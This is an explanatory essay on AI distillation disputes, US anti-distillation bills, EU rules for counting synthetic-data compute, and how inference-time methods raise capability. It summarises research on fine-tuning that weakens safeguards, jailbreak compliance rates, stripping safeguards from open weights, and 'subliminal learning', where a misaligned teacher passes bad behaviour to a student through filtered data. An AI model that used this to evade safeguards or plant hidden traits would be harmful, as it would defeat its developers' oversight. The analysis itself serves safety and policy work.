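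Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends on American models "in significant part". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded in November that "much" of the apparent progress depends on extracted abilities. They also reported that an American developer had tested the newest published model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The agencies say that Z.AI had trained on billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

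This shows that Z.AI caught up quickly in one dangerous area, but not why. A proper test would compare its model with another that had the same starting weights, computing power and engineers but no answers from American models. DeepSeek's experiment with the two Qwen models came close to this on a small scale, and distillation brought a large benefit. But Z.AI still had to build a model that could learn from the answers it collected. The evidence therefore better supports the view that distillation is one important factor among several than the claim that it is the main one.

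### What a teacher's owner can object to

Distillation is not itself illegal and is common outside China, as AsiaOne notes. A developer that wants to stop it has to show that the copying or the means of access was unlawful, or that a contract was broken.

Copyright is the weakest basis. American law requires a human author, and the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't normally give a person enough control over the answer to count as its author. A chatbot's summary of the bridge closure probably belongs to nobody, though the newspaper owns any wording repeated from its article. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assigned users any rights the companies may have in the answers. The headnotes in the ROSS case were different because human editors had written them.

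Contracts give a developer stronger grounds to object. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. These terms may not cover the newspaper's small summarising model, since the newspaper doesn't sell AI. Contracts also bind only the people who accept them. If the newspaper publishes its 5,000 summaries, a startup that hasn't accepted OpenAI's terms can download them and train a chatbot without breaching those terms.

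American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence in 1996 against a man who copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM, even though it assumed that the listings were not under copyright. In 2024, federal judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which collects and sells public web data. He objected to X using its terms to create a private copyright system over posts it did not own. Courts could therefore either uphold or reject a contract claim over copying chatbot answers that nobody owns.

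Trade secret law might also apply, although a company that sells answers to the public can hardly call each one a secret. In Compulife v. Newman, an appeals court in Atlanta held in 2020 that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret. No person could have collected them all by hand, even though anyone could look up a single quote. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that Congress address the relationship between distillation and trade secret theft. Fraud is more straightforward, because a company that opens accounts under false names has deceived the seller regardless of what it does with the answers.

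### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would turn some breaches of contract into grounds for sanctions. As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model, where the person does one of the following:

- gets around technical, contractual or geographic limits on access
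- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to develop or train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of requests from their volume and timing. The government would publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. It could also freeze their American assets. Training that the model's owner allows would be exempt.

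The third condition gives private companies a lot of influence over who the government can punish. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that terms of service vary, change often and may prohibit things that pose little security risk. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" also covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are. A French company that trained a customer service model on Claude's answers could therefore count as an entity of concern, while an American company that did the same would face only a contract dispute.

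The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, the day before the White House published a memo on the subject, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill had still not become law on 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

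A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the institute would first have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing of open models. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its session ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

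### Are the developers being inconsistent?

Writers, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. Critics see a contradiction when the same companies object to others training on their models' answers. Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's accusations as part of a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

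Google's position on training is the easiest to use against the company. Kent Walker argued that training is like an art student's visit to a gallery. If so, there is nothing wrong with training a student model on Gemini's answers, as long as it doesn't repeat them.

Anthropic can reply that it considers distillation a legitimate technique and objects to fraudulent accounts, broken terms and the evasion of its ban on Chinese customers. People who open a Claude account accept a contract, which readers of an open web page usually don't. This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to everything developers have trained on. Anthropic itself downloaded pirated books, and many publishers use robots.txt to refuse training.

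A developer could also argue that a student model competes directly with its teacher, while a language model doesn't replace a novel. The Third Circuit's reasoning in the ROSS case supports this argument, because ROSS used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. But the same reasoning also supports the case of a newspaper whose articles help a chatbot answer questions about the news, and Judge Chhabria's concern about a flooded market supports the case of novelists.

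A developer can fairly be accused of inconsistency if it calls the learning itself theft, but the accusation is much weaker if the developer is complaining about fraud. The newspaper uses its "ai-train=no" signal to ask for much the same thing as Anthropic does in its terms. A developer that wants rivals to honour its terms should therefore honour the newspaper's signal, especially as the newspaper owns copyright in its articles and the developer probably owns none in its model's answers.

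### Safety is a separate argument

Politicians often combine the commercial and safety arguments. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the House bill, on both the theft of American intellectual property and the need to keep advanced cyber abilities from China. But either concern can arise without the other. Anthropic loses sales if a rival copies Claude's skill at writing spreadsheets, though this endangers nobody. A model that can plan cyberattacks is dangerous even if its developer paid full price for the answers it was trained on and had permission to use them.

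Anthropic's main safety claim is that student models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Its February post gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A student imitates the text it is trained on. If a developer collects only useful answers to coding questions, that text contains no examples of refusing a dangerous request.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested something similar in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures rose about as much with Dolly, a set of answers written by people, so fine-tuning on ordinary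 answers weakened the safeguards whether a model or people had written the answers.

Tests of DeepSeek's models gave similar results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. The National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in September 2025 that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek's decisions about safety training may explain much of that difference. Safeguards don't carry over reliably in distillation, but a developer can include refusals in the data or train the student to refuse afterwards. Some traits can also pass to a student through generated data that never mentions them.

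If the student's developer publishes the weights, safeguards may not last anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Published models made without distillation, including American ones, have the same weakness.

Safeguards also can't settle concerns about military use, because a student model that refuses to help criminals could still be useful to an army. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the White House memo, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S.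 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, distillation poses less of a military and commercial danger.

The House bill's definition fits these risks poorly. It would cover the French customer service model but miss a military laboratory that distilled a published American model, because the bill protects only closed models. A safety rule should instead require tests of the student model before anyone releases its weights, because a regulator can't assume that the student learned the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities. Training the newspaper's summarising model might break a contract, but the model would pass such tests easily.

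## Synthetic data: when generated text counts as training

Besides distilling other companies' models, developers use models to generate trillions of tokens of training text. Generating the text is inference, but the European Commission counts much of the compute it uses towards the training compute of the model later trained on the text. If the developer publishes the text, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, even though the finished model is the same.

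### How models write training data

Developers often have a generator model rewrite millions of pages of existing documents, as with the paraphrase of the bridge article. Software then discards garbled or repetitive results. It can also check maths answers and run generated code, but prose has no such test, so developers often have a second model grade it.

The use of synthetic data has grown quickly in the K2 family of open models. *K2-V2* (2025) favoured natural text in pre-training and added about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small Mistral model had written from web documents. Eleven months later, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reported about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, in training runs of 22 trillion tokens for the smaller models and about 15 trillion for the largest. If the smaller models trained on all of it, synthetic text made up about 45% of their training data. The developers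 didn't check most of the maths solutions or run most of the code, because strict filtering would have reduced the variety of the text.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) suggests a similar proportion. A contractor, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were reworded web pages. The collection held 20 trillion tokens, so about 40% of it was synthetic if it included all the generated text.

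*It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. When the researchers pre-trained their 600-million-weight model on web pages instead, it gave no valid answers without further training. That result may not hold for large models. The K2-Horizon developers found that maths and instruction-style text helped small models quickly but the gains then levelled off, while web text became more useful as models grew.

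Reinforcement learning also depends on generated text, although the program may use each piece only once. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. One common method scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, then subtracts the group's average, 0.25. Right answers then score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

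A program can therefore generate a lot of text for each useful update. At the usual 2 FLOP per weight per token for generation and 6 for training, a program that generates four attempts for every one it trains on uses 8 FLOP on generation for every 6 on training. Generation also takes more time per FLOP than training, because the model produces one token at a time but can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

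### What the Commission counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced abilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's preamble includes "synthetic data generation" in that total. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the general rule that providers have to count all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities.

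| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers in reinforcement learning | No |
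| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards | No |

The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the ten. The same reasoning covers reinforcement learning attempts that the program discards. But a developer that generates a whole dataset, decides it is useless and starts again with a better instruction can treat the first dataset as a failed experiment. Outsiders may find it hard to tell heavy filtering from a failed experiment.

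The distillation exclusion covers only the training that produced the parent model. If the parent then generates private training data for a student, the forward passes used to generate it count. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, states that a distilled model must include the FLOP used to create the original. The annex plainly excludes those FLOP, whether or not the parent and the student are the same model. DLA Piper's reading does fit a student that starts from the parent's weights, because the annex requires providers to count the training behind weights they reuse.

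The European Commission does not appear to have revised these rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another, but reports no change to the counting rules. The July date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission adopted them. The Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still described the 2025 text in late April 2026.

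For models without systemic risk, the annex defines training compute more narrowly, as only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". This affects which models reach the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For example, training a model with two billion weights on eight trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. If a generator with 100 billion weights wrote one trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. On the most natural reading, generating the tokens doesn't directly contribute to updating the small model's weights, so the total stays just under the threshold. Its developer might then avoid duties such as publishing a summary of the training data, although the Commission can still treat the model as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks.

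### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. The training itself takes:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. To get them, a generator with 400 billion weights wrote five trillion tokens, and the developer discarded four trillion. Writing them took:

2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

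| What the developer counts | Generation | Total | Past 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated tokens, as the annex requires for private data | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Only the tokens it kept | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| No generated tokens, because the data is public | 0 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model is the same in each row. The calculation leaves out the compute the generator uses to read its input. If the generator reworded documents as long as its output, reading them would add about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 1.52 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

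The compute needed to generate text depends heavily on the generator's size. Niklaus and colleagues used a generator with one billion weights by default in their experiments. Writing five trillion tokens with a model of that size would take only 10²² FLOP, or 0.1% of the threshold. Developers who mainly reword web pages may therefore add very little to their totals, while those who use a large model to write long solutions could add a lot.

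The annex doesn't say whether a developer must publish the discarded text for the exemption for public data to apply. Suppose the developer publishes only the trillion tokens it kept. Generating the other four trillion took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting that compute would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold. But if all five trillion were necessary to produce the published trillion, as the Commission's example of 100 samples implies, the exemption should cover the compute used to generate all of them.

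### The margin of error and the incentives

Providers may report any estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the true total is 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the lowest acceptable estimate is about 8.6 × 10²⁴, because the true total is 30% above that. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working document from the Commission body that enforces these rules, had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

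A provider that has calculated 1.12 × 10²⁵ can't honestly report 8.6 × 10²⁴. But a provider may be truly uncertain, for instance if it buys generated text and doesn't know how large the generator was or how much the supplier discarded. Providers have to document their assumptions, and the AI Office can now ask about them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

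The exemption for public data makes sense when a developer uses data made by others. About 70% of the training text for *Motif 3* (2026) came from a collection that Nvidia had published, and Motif's developers could hardly have worked out how much computation went into any synthetic text in it. The Commission's stated reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer that generated the data itself has neither problem, yet it can remove 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its total by putting the dataset online. Outsiders could then inspect the data, which is useful, but the model would be no less capable.

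*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also favours exempting open resources, but suggests that regulators may want to count anything the developer released shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months. Such a rule would close most of the gap in the Commission's text if it also covered data the developer releases during or after training.

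Counting discarded samples also has a drawback, because developers who filter carefully have more computation counted. A developer near the threshold could keep mediocre text to avoid generating more, or pay people to write, which takes almost no computation. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for money and computation, so that a developer can't avoid both by spending more of one and less of the other. Still, the Commission is right to count discards. Keeping the best of five generated answers makes better training data than keeping the first, and the extra computation is part of the reason the model improves.

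The exclusion for parent models leaves out much more compute. If the 400-billion-weight generator trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the total for the model that learned from it. Casper and colleagues call this kind of omission the "distillation loophole". They credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, but the final annex excludes the compute used to train them.

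*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every computation that could have affected the result, including the computation behind AI-generated inputs, unless a person has significantly changed them. Under that rule, the example model's total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the total for the newspaper's small summarising model would also include the computation behind the chatbot whose 5,000 summaries it learned from, so the small model would seem to need the same oversight as the chatbot. The Commission's count avoids that absurd result but could miss a student model that has learned its teacher's dangerous abilities. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, whatever the count.

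### Do the source's conditions survive rewriting?

The developer has to copy the bridge article before a generator can reword it. The developer needs permission or an exception for that copy, whatever the generator writes afterwards. In the EU, the developer would normally rely on the text and data mining exception, so the newspaper's opt-out applies to the copying.

If the rewritten text closely follows the article's wording or structure, training on it may copy the article again. ROSS lost even though a contractor had first turned Westlaw's headnotes into questions, and a developer would struggle to explain why a model's rewriting should change the result. If the new text keeps only the facts, the newspaper has no copyright claim over it and can complain only about the first copy. That copy may have existed for a few minutes on a private server, so the newspaper would have trouble proving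 it.

Licences are easier to get around. Although the newspaper's example licence prohibits training, a developer could pay one cent for retrieval, have a generator rewrite the article as its "answer", and train every future model on the result. The developer would argue that it used the article only as input and trained only on its own generator's text. A court could interpret the IETF draft's definition of training to include indirect use, but the newspaper shouldn't depend on that. Its licence should expressly prohibit training on text that a model generates from the newspaper's articles.

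Rewriting can do more for privacy if it removes the personal details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, advise companies to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and to replace real data with synthetic data afterwards where feasible. A generator could turn the resident's message about the bridge and the dialysis appointment into a request from an invented person in an invented town, so a model trained on that version would learn nothing about the mother.

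The EDPB treats collecting and storing scraped personal data as processing under the GDPR, so a company needs a legal basis for both even if it later replaces every name with an invented one. The same should apply when a company uses a private chat to produce training data. If the company has promised not to train on chats, a user would reasonably expect the promise to cover rewritten versions. A company that doesn't intend its promise to cover them should say so in its privacy settings.

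These duties are of little use if nobody can trace a generated text to its source. A developer can store the source page's address with each rewrite, then find and delete the rewrites if the publisher later opts out. Tracing is harder when a generator combines several documents or writes from its weights alone. The European Commission requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the newspaper could not learn from a summary that listed only "synthetic data" whether its articles were used. The record should also name the generator, because a model can learn more from generated text than the words contain.

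### Traits that pass through unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model passed a trait to another through generated text that did not mention it. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers without the instruction about owls. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

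Cloud and colleagues got similar results with computer code and worked maths solutions, though some traits passed more strongly than others. They also fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in a broad range of situations. Its students picked up the bad behaviour from numbers, even though the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal vectors in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to predict those numbers, its weights change to produce a similar shift, which also affects what it writes about animals. The researchers couldn't make a model favour some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by adding a direction to its vectors, and a preference for those animals didn't pass through the numbers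 either. A direction taken from one model helped much less in predicting another model's text, which would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights.

Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are closer to real training data than random numbers are. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model given no such instruction.

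| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in the student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The student model picked up the teacher model's preference even when the training sentences contradicted it. A teacher with a preference for dolphins faithfully reworded statements such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so the frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

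These experiments used the same model as teacher and student, and only two of the five animals produced a large effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding with animals, actors and politicians, but the effect varied a lot in strength. Alibaba's Qwen showed a much larger effect than Google's Gemma, and Mistral's small Ministral model showed essentially none. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also become more inclined towards traits related to the teacher's. In a test with 30 favourite colours, transfer was strong within groups of similar colours. A developer that checks a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss part of the effect.

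*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that the effect matters much in practice. The researchers trained adapters of different sizes on numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for wolves. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The rate rose to 20.8% with a small adapter of rank 8, peaked at 50.4% with rank 32 and fell to 22.0% with rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32, where the rate dropped to 12.9%, when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during fine-tuning.

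Reworded web pages used in pre-training are less likely to carry hidden preferences from the generator, because pre-training changes all the weights and the generator is often unrelated to the new model. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on data written by another copy of it, especially with adapters. Nief and colleagues couldn't find out how OpenAI's service fine-tunes its models, so their explanation may not cover the strongest of the original results.

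A harmful trait would be more serious than a taste for dolphins, and reading the generated text might not reveal it. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator itself for unwanted behaviour and recording which text it produced. Both take few resources compared with generating trillions of tokens. The records would help the developer count the computation, find the sources and, if the generator later turns out to have a fault, identify which models to test again.

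## Compute thresholds and capability gained after training

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is before anyone uses it, but they can't test it before it is trained. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have therefore tied their strictest duties to training compute, which developers have to plan before training starts. This approach worked best when developers improved models mainly by training them on more data. They can now also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

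### Why legislators count training compute

Training compute rises with both the number of weights and the amount of text, so a legislator can set one threshold instead of two. The European Commission gives this as a reason for using training compute, and adds that providers can estimate it fairly easily. Because providers reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold.

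Training compute has also been a fairly good guide to capability. The 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, provided the developer chose a suitable model size:

error with ten times the compute = old error × 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89 × old error

Each tenfold increase therefore cut the error by about 11%. Models with lower prediction error have generally also done better at exams and programming, though the relationship is much weaker for any single skill.

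The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and it can overstate or understate what a model can do. A speech-to-text model might take 10²⁴ FLOP to train and still only transcribe speech. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights on each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, yet R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, was among the strongest models in the world in early 2025.

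### The thresholds in three laws

A provider whose model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because someone still has to check that a powerful model's safeguards work. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

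California and New York set the threshold ten times higher than the EU does. The table compares the EU rules with the text of *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, and with New York's final definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
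| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count | Count |
| Can the regulator add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer contest the result? | Yes | No special procedure | No special procedure |
| Test for the heavier duties | None beyond systemic risk | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

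Because the state laws count later training, a developer can't avoid them by stopping pre-training just below the threshold. If it uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which passes the threshold. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If one company publishes the pre-trained weights and another does the reinforcement learning, on the most natural reading neither company has used enough.

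New York's law originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for their final training run cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole text and doesn't mention distillation. A student model that cost $6 million to train would have counted under the first version, but now counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, however capable its teacher was.

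Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced compute with revenue as the test for which developers have the heaviest duties. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

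In the EU, the debate has been over whether the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Reviewing the threshold first is risky because a higher one would leave more capable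 models below it, and the Commission would need good criteria to decide which of those to designate.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

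Suppose the regional newspaper wants an assistant that knows its archive of 500,000 articles, or 500 million tokens. It starts with a model with 200 billion weights that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the newspaper would become a provider if its own training of the model used more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the newspaper does | Training compute | Share of the limit |
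|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes all the weights on the archive once | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.01% |
| Trains an adapter on the archive once | About 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.007% |
| Writes a 10,000-token system prompt, the instructions that the model sees before every question | None | 0% |
| Puts the archive in a retrieval database | None | 0% |

Training the adapter takes less computation because the original weights stay frozen. To reach the limit by fine-tuning, the newspaper would have to train on its archive 10,000 times. If the newspaper fine-tuned the model through the developer's online service, the Commission might not treat the newspaper as the one modifying it, since control of the weights is an important factor.

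The guidelines don't mention prompts or retrieval databases, but neither involves training, so neither can count towards the fine-tuning limit. The model processes the newspaper's system prompt for each question, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP unless the system stores the results. After 1.5 billion questions, processing the prompt would have taken as much computation as the fine-tuning limit allows, but the newspaper would still not be a provider.

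If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the company must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new version.

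The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. It justifies the limit by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including ordinary fine-tuning and likely prompts. That division of work is sensible for the newspaper's assistant, but it works less well when someone downloads published weights and fine-tunes away the safeguards, which takes very little compute. However, the guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative" and base the test on a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that the person had become a provider.

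### Getting more from the same weights

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed, such as better prompts and tool use, raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Reasoning models have since made it much easier to get better answers by using more computation, and developers now publish results for the same model under different conditions.

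In February 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It compared the model's direct answers with its answers after up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, and with those of a system that made many parallel attempts and scored them with another model. DeepSeek gave its small distilled models 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer. OpenAI tested o3 with and without the ability to run Python programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. In it, a model repeatedly rewrote the agent software that gave it tools and fed the results back to it. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and tested each new version of the software on real programming problems.

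| Model | What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Longer reasoning | GPQA | 68.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many attempts with long reasoning | GPQA | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 64 attempts and a vote | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | Python | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Better agent software | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |

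With voting over 64 attempts, the seven-billion-weight model beat a single attempt by its much larger teacher, which scored 79.8%. If the answers were of similar length, this took about 12 times as much computation per problem as asking the teacher once. Voting works because wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ while correct ones agree, so it can't help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

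When a user can check each result, one success is enough. If a model succeeds with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt were independent, a model that finds a working attack on a piece of software 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. Repeated attempts are still more worrying in hacking than in tasks where someone has to judge each answer, because an attacker can easily tell whether an attack worked.

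The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this more directly in March 2026. It had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The larger budget required more money but no extra skill from the person running the attack. For a model the size of the one in the newspaper example, 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/450,000 of its training compute.

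These models are no longer the best available, and many current ones reason at length by default, so the size of the gains may differ today. The results still show that training does not give a model one fixed level of capability. A developer that tests a model with a small budget could seriously underestimate what a determined user can do with it.

### Ord's argument

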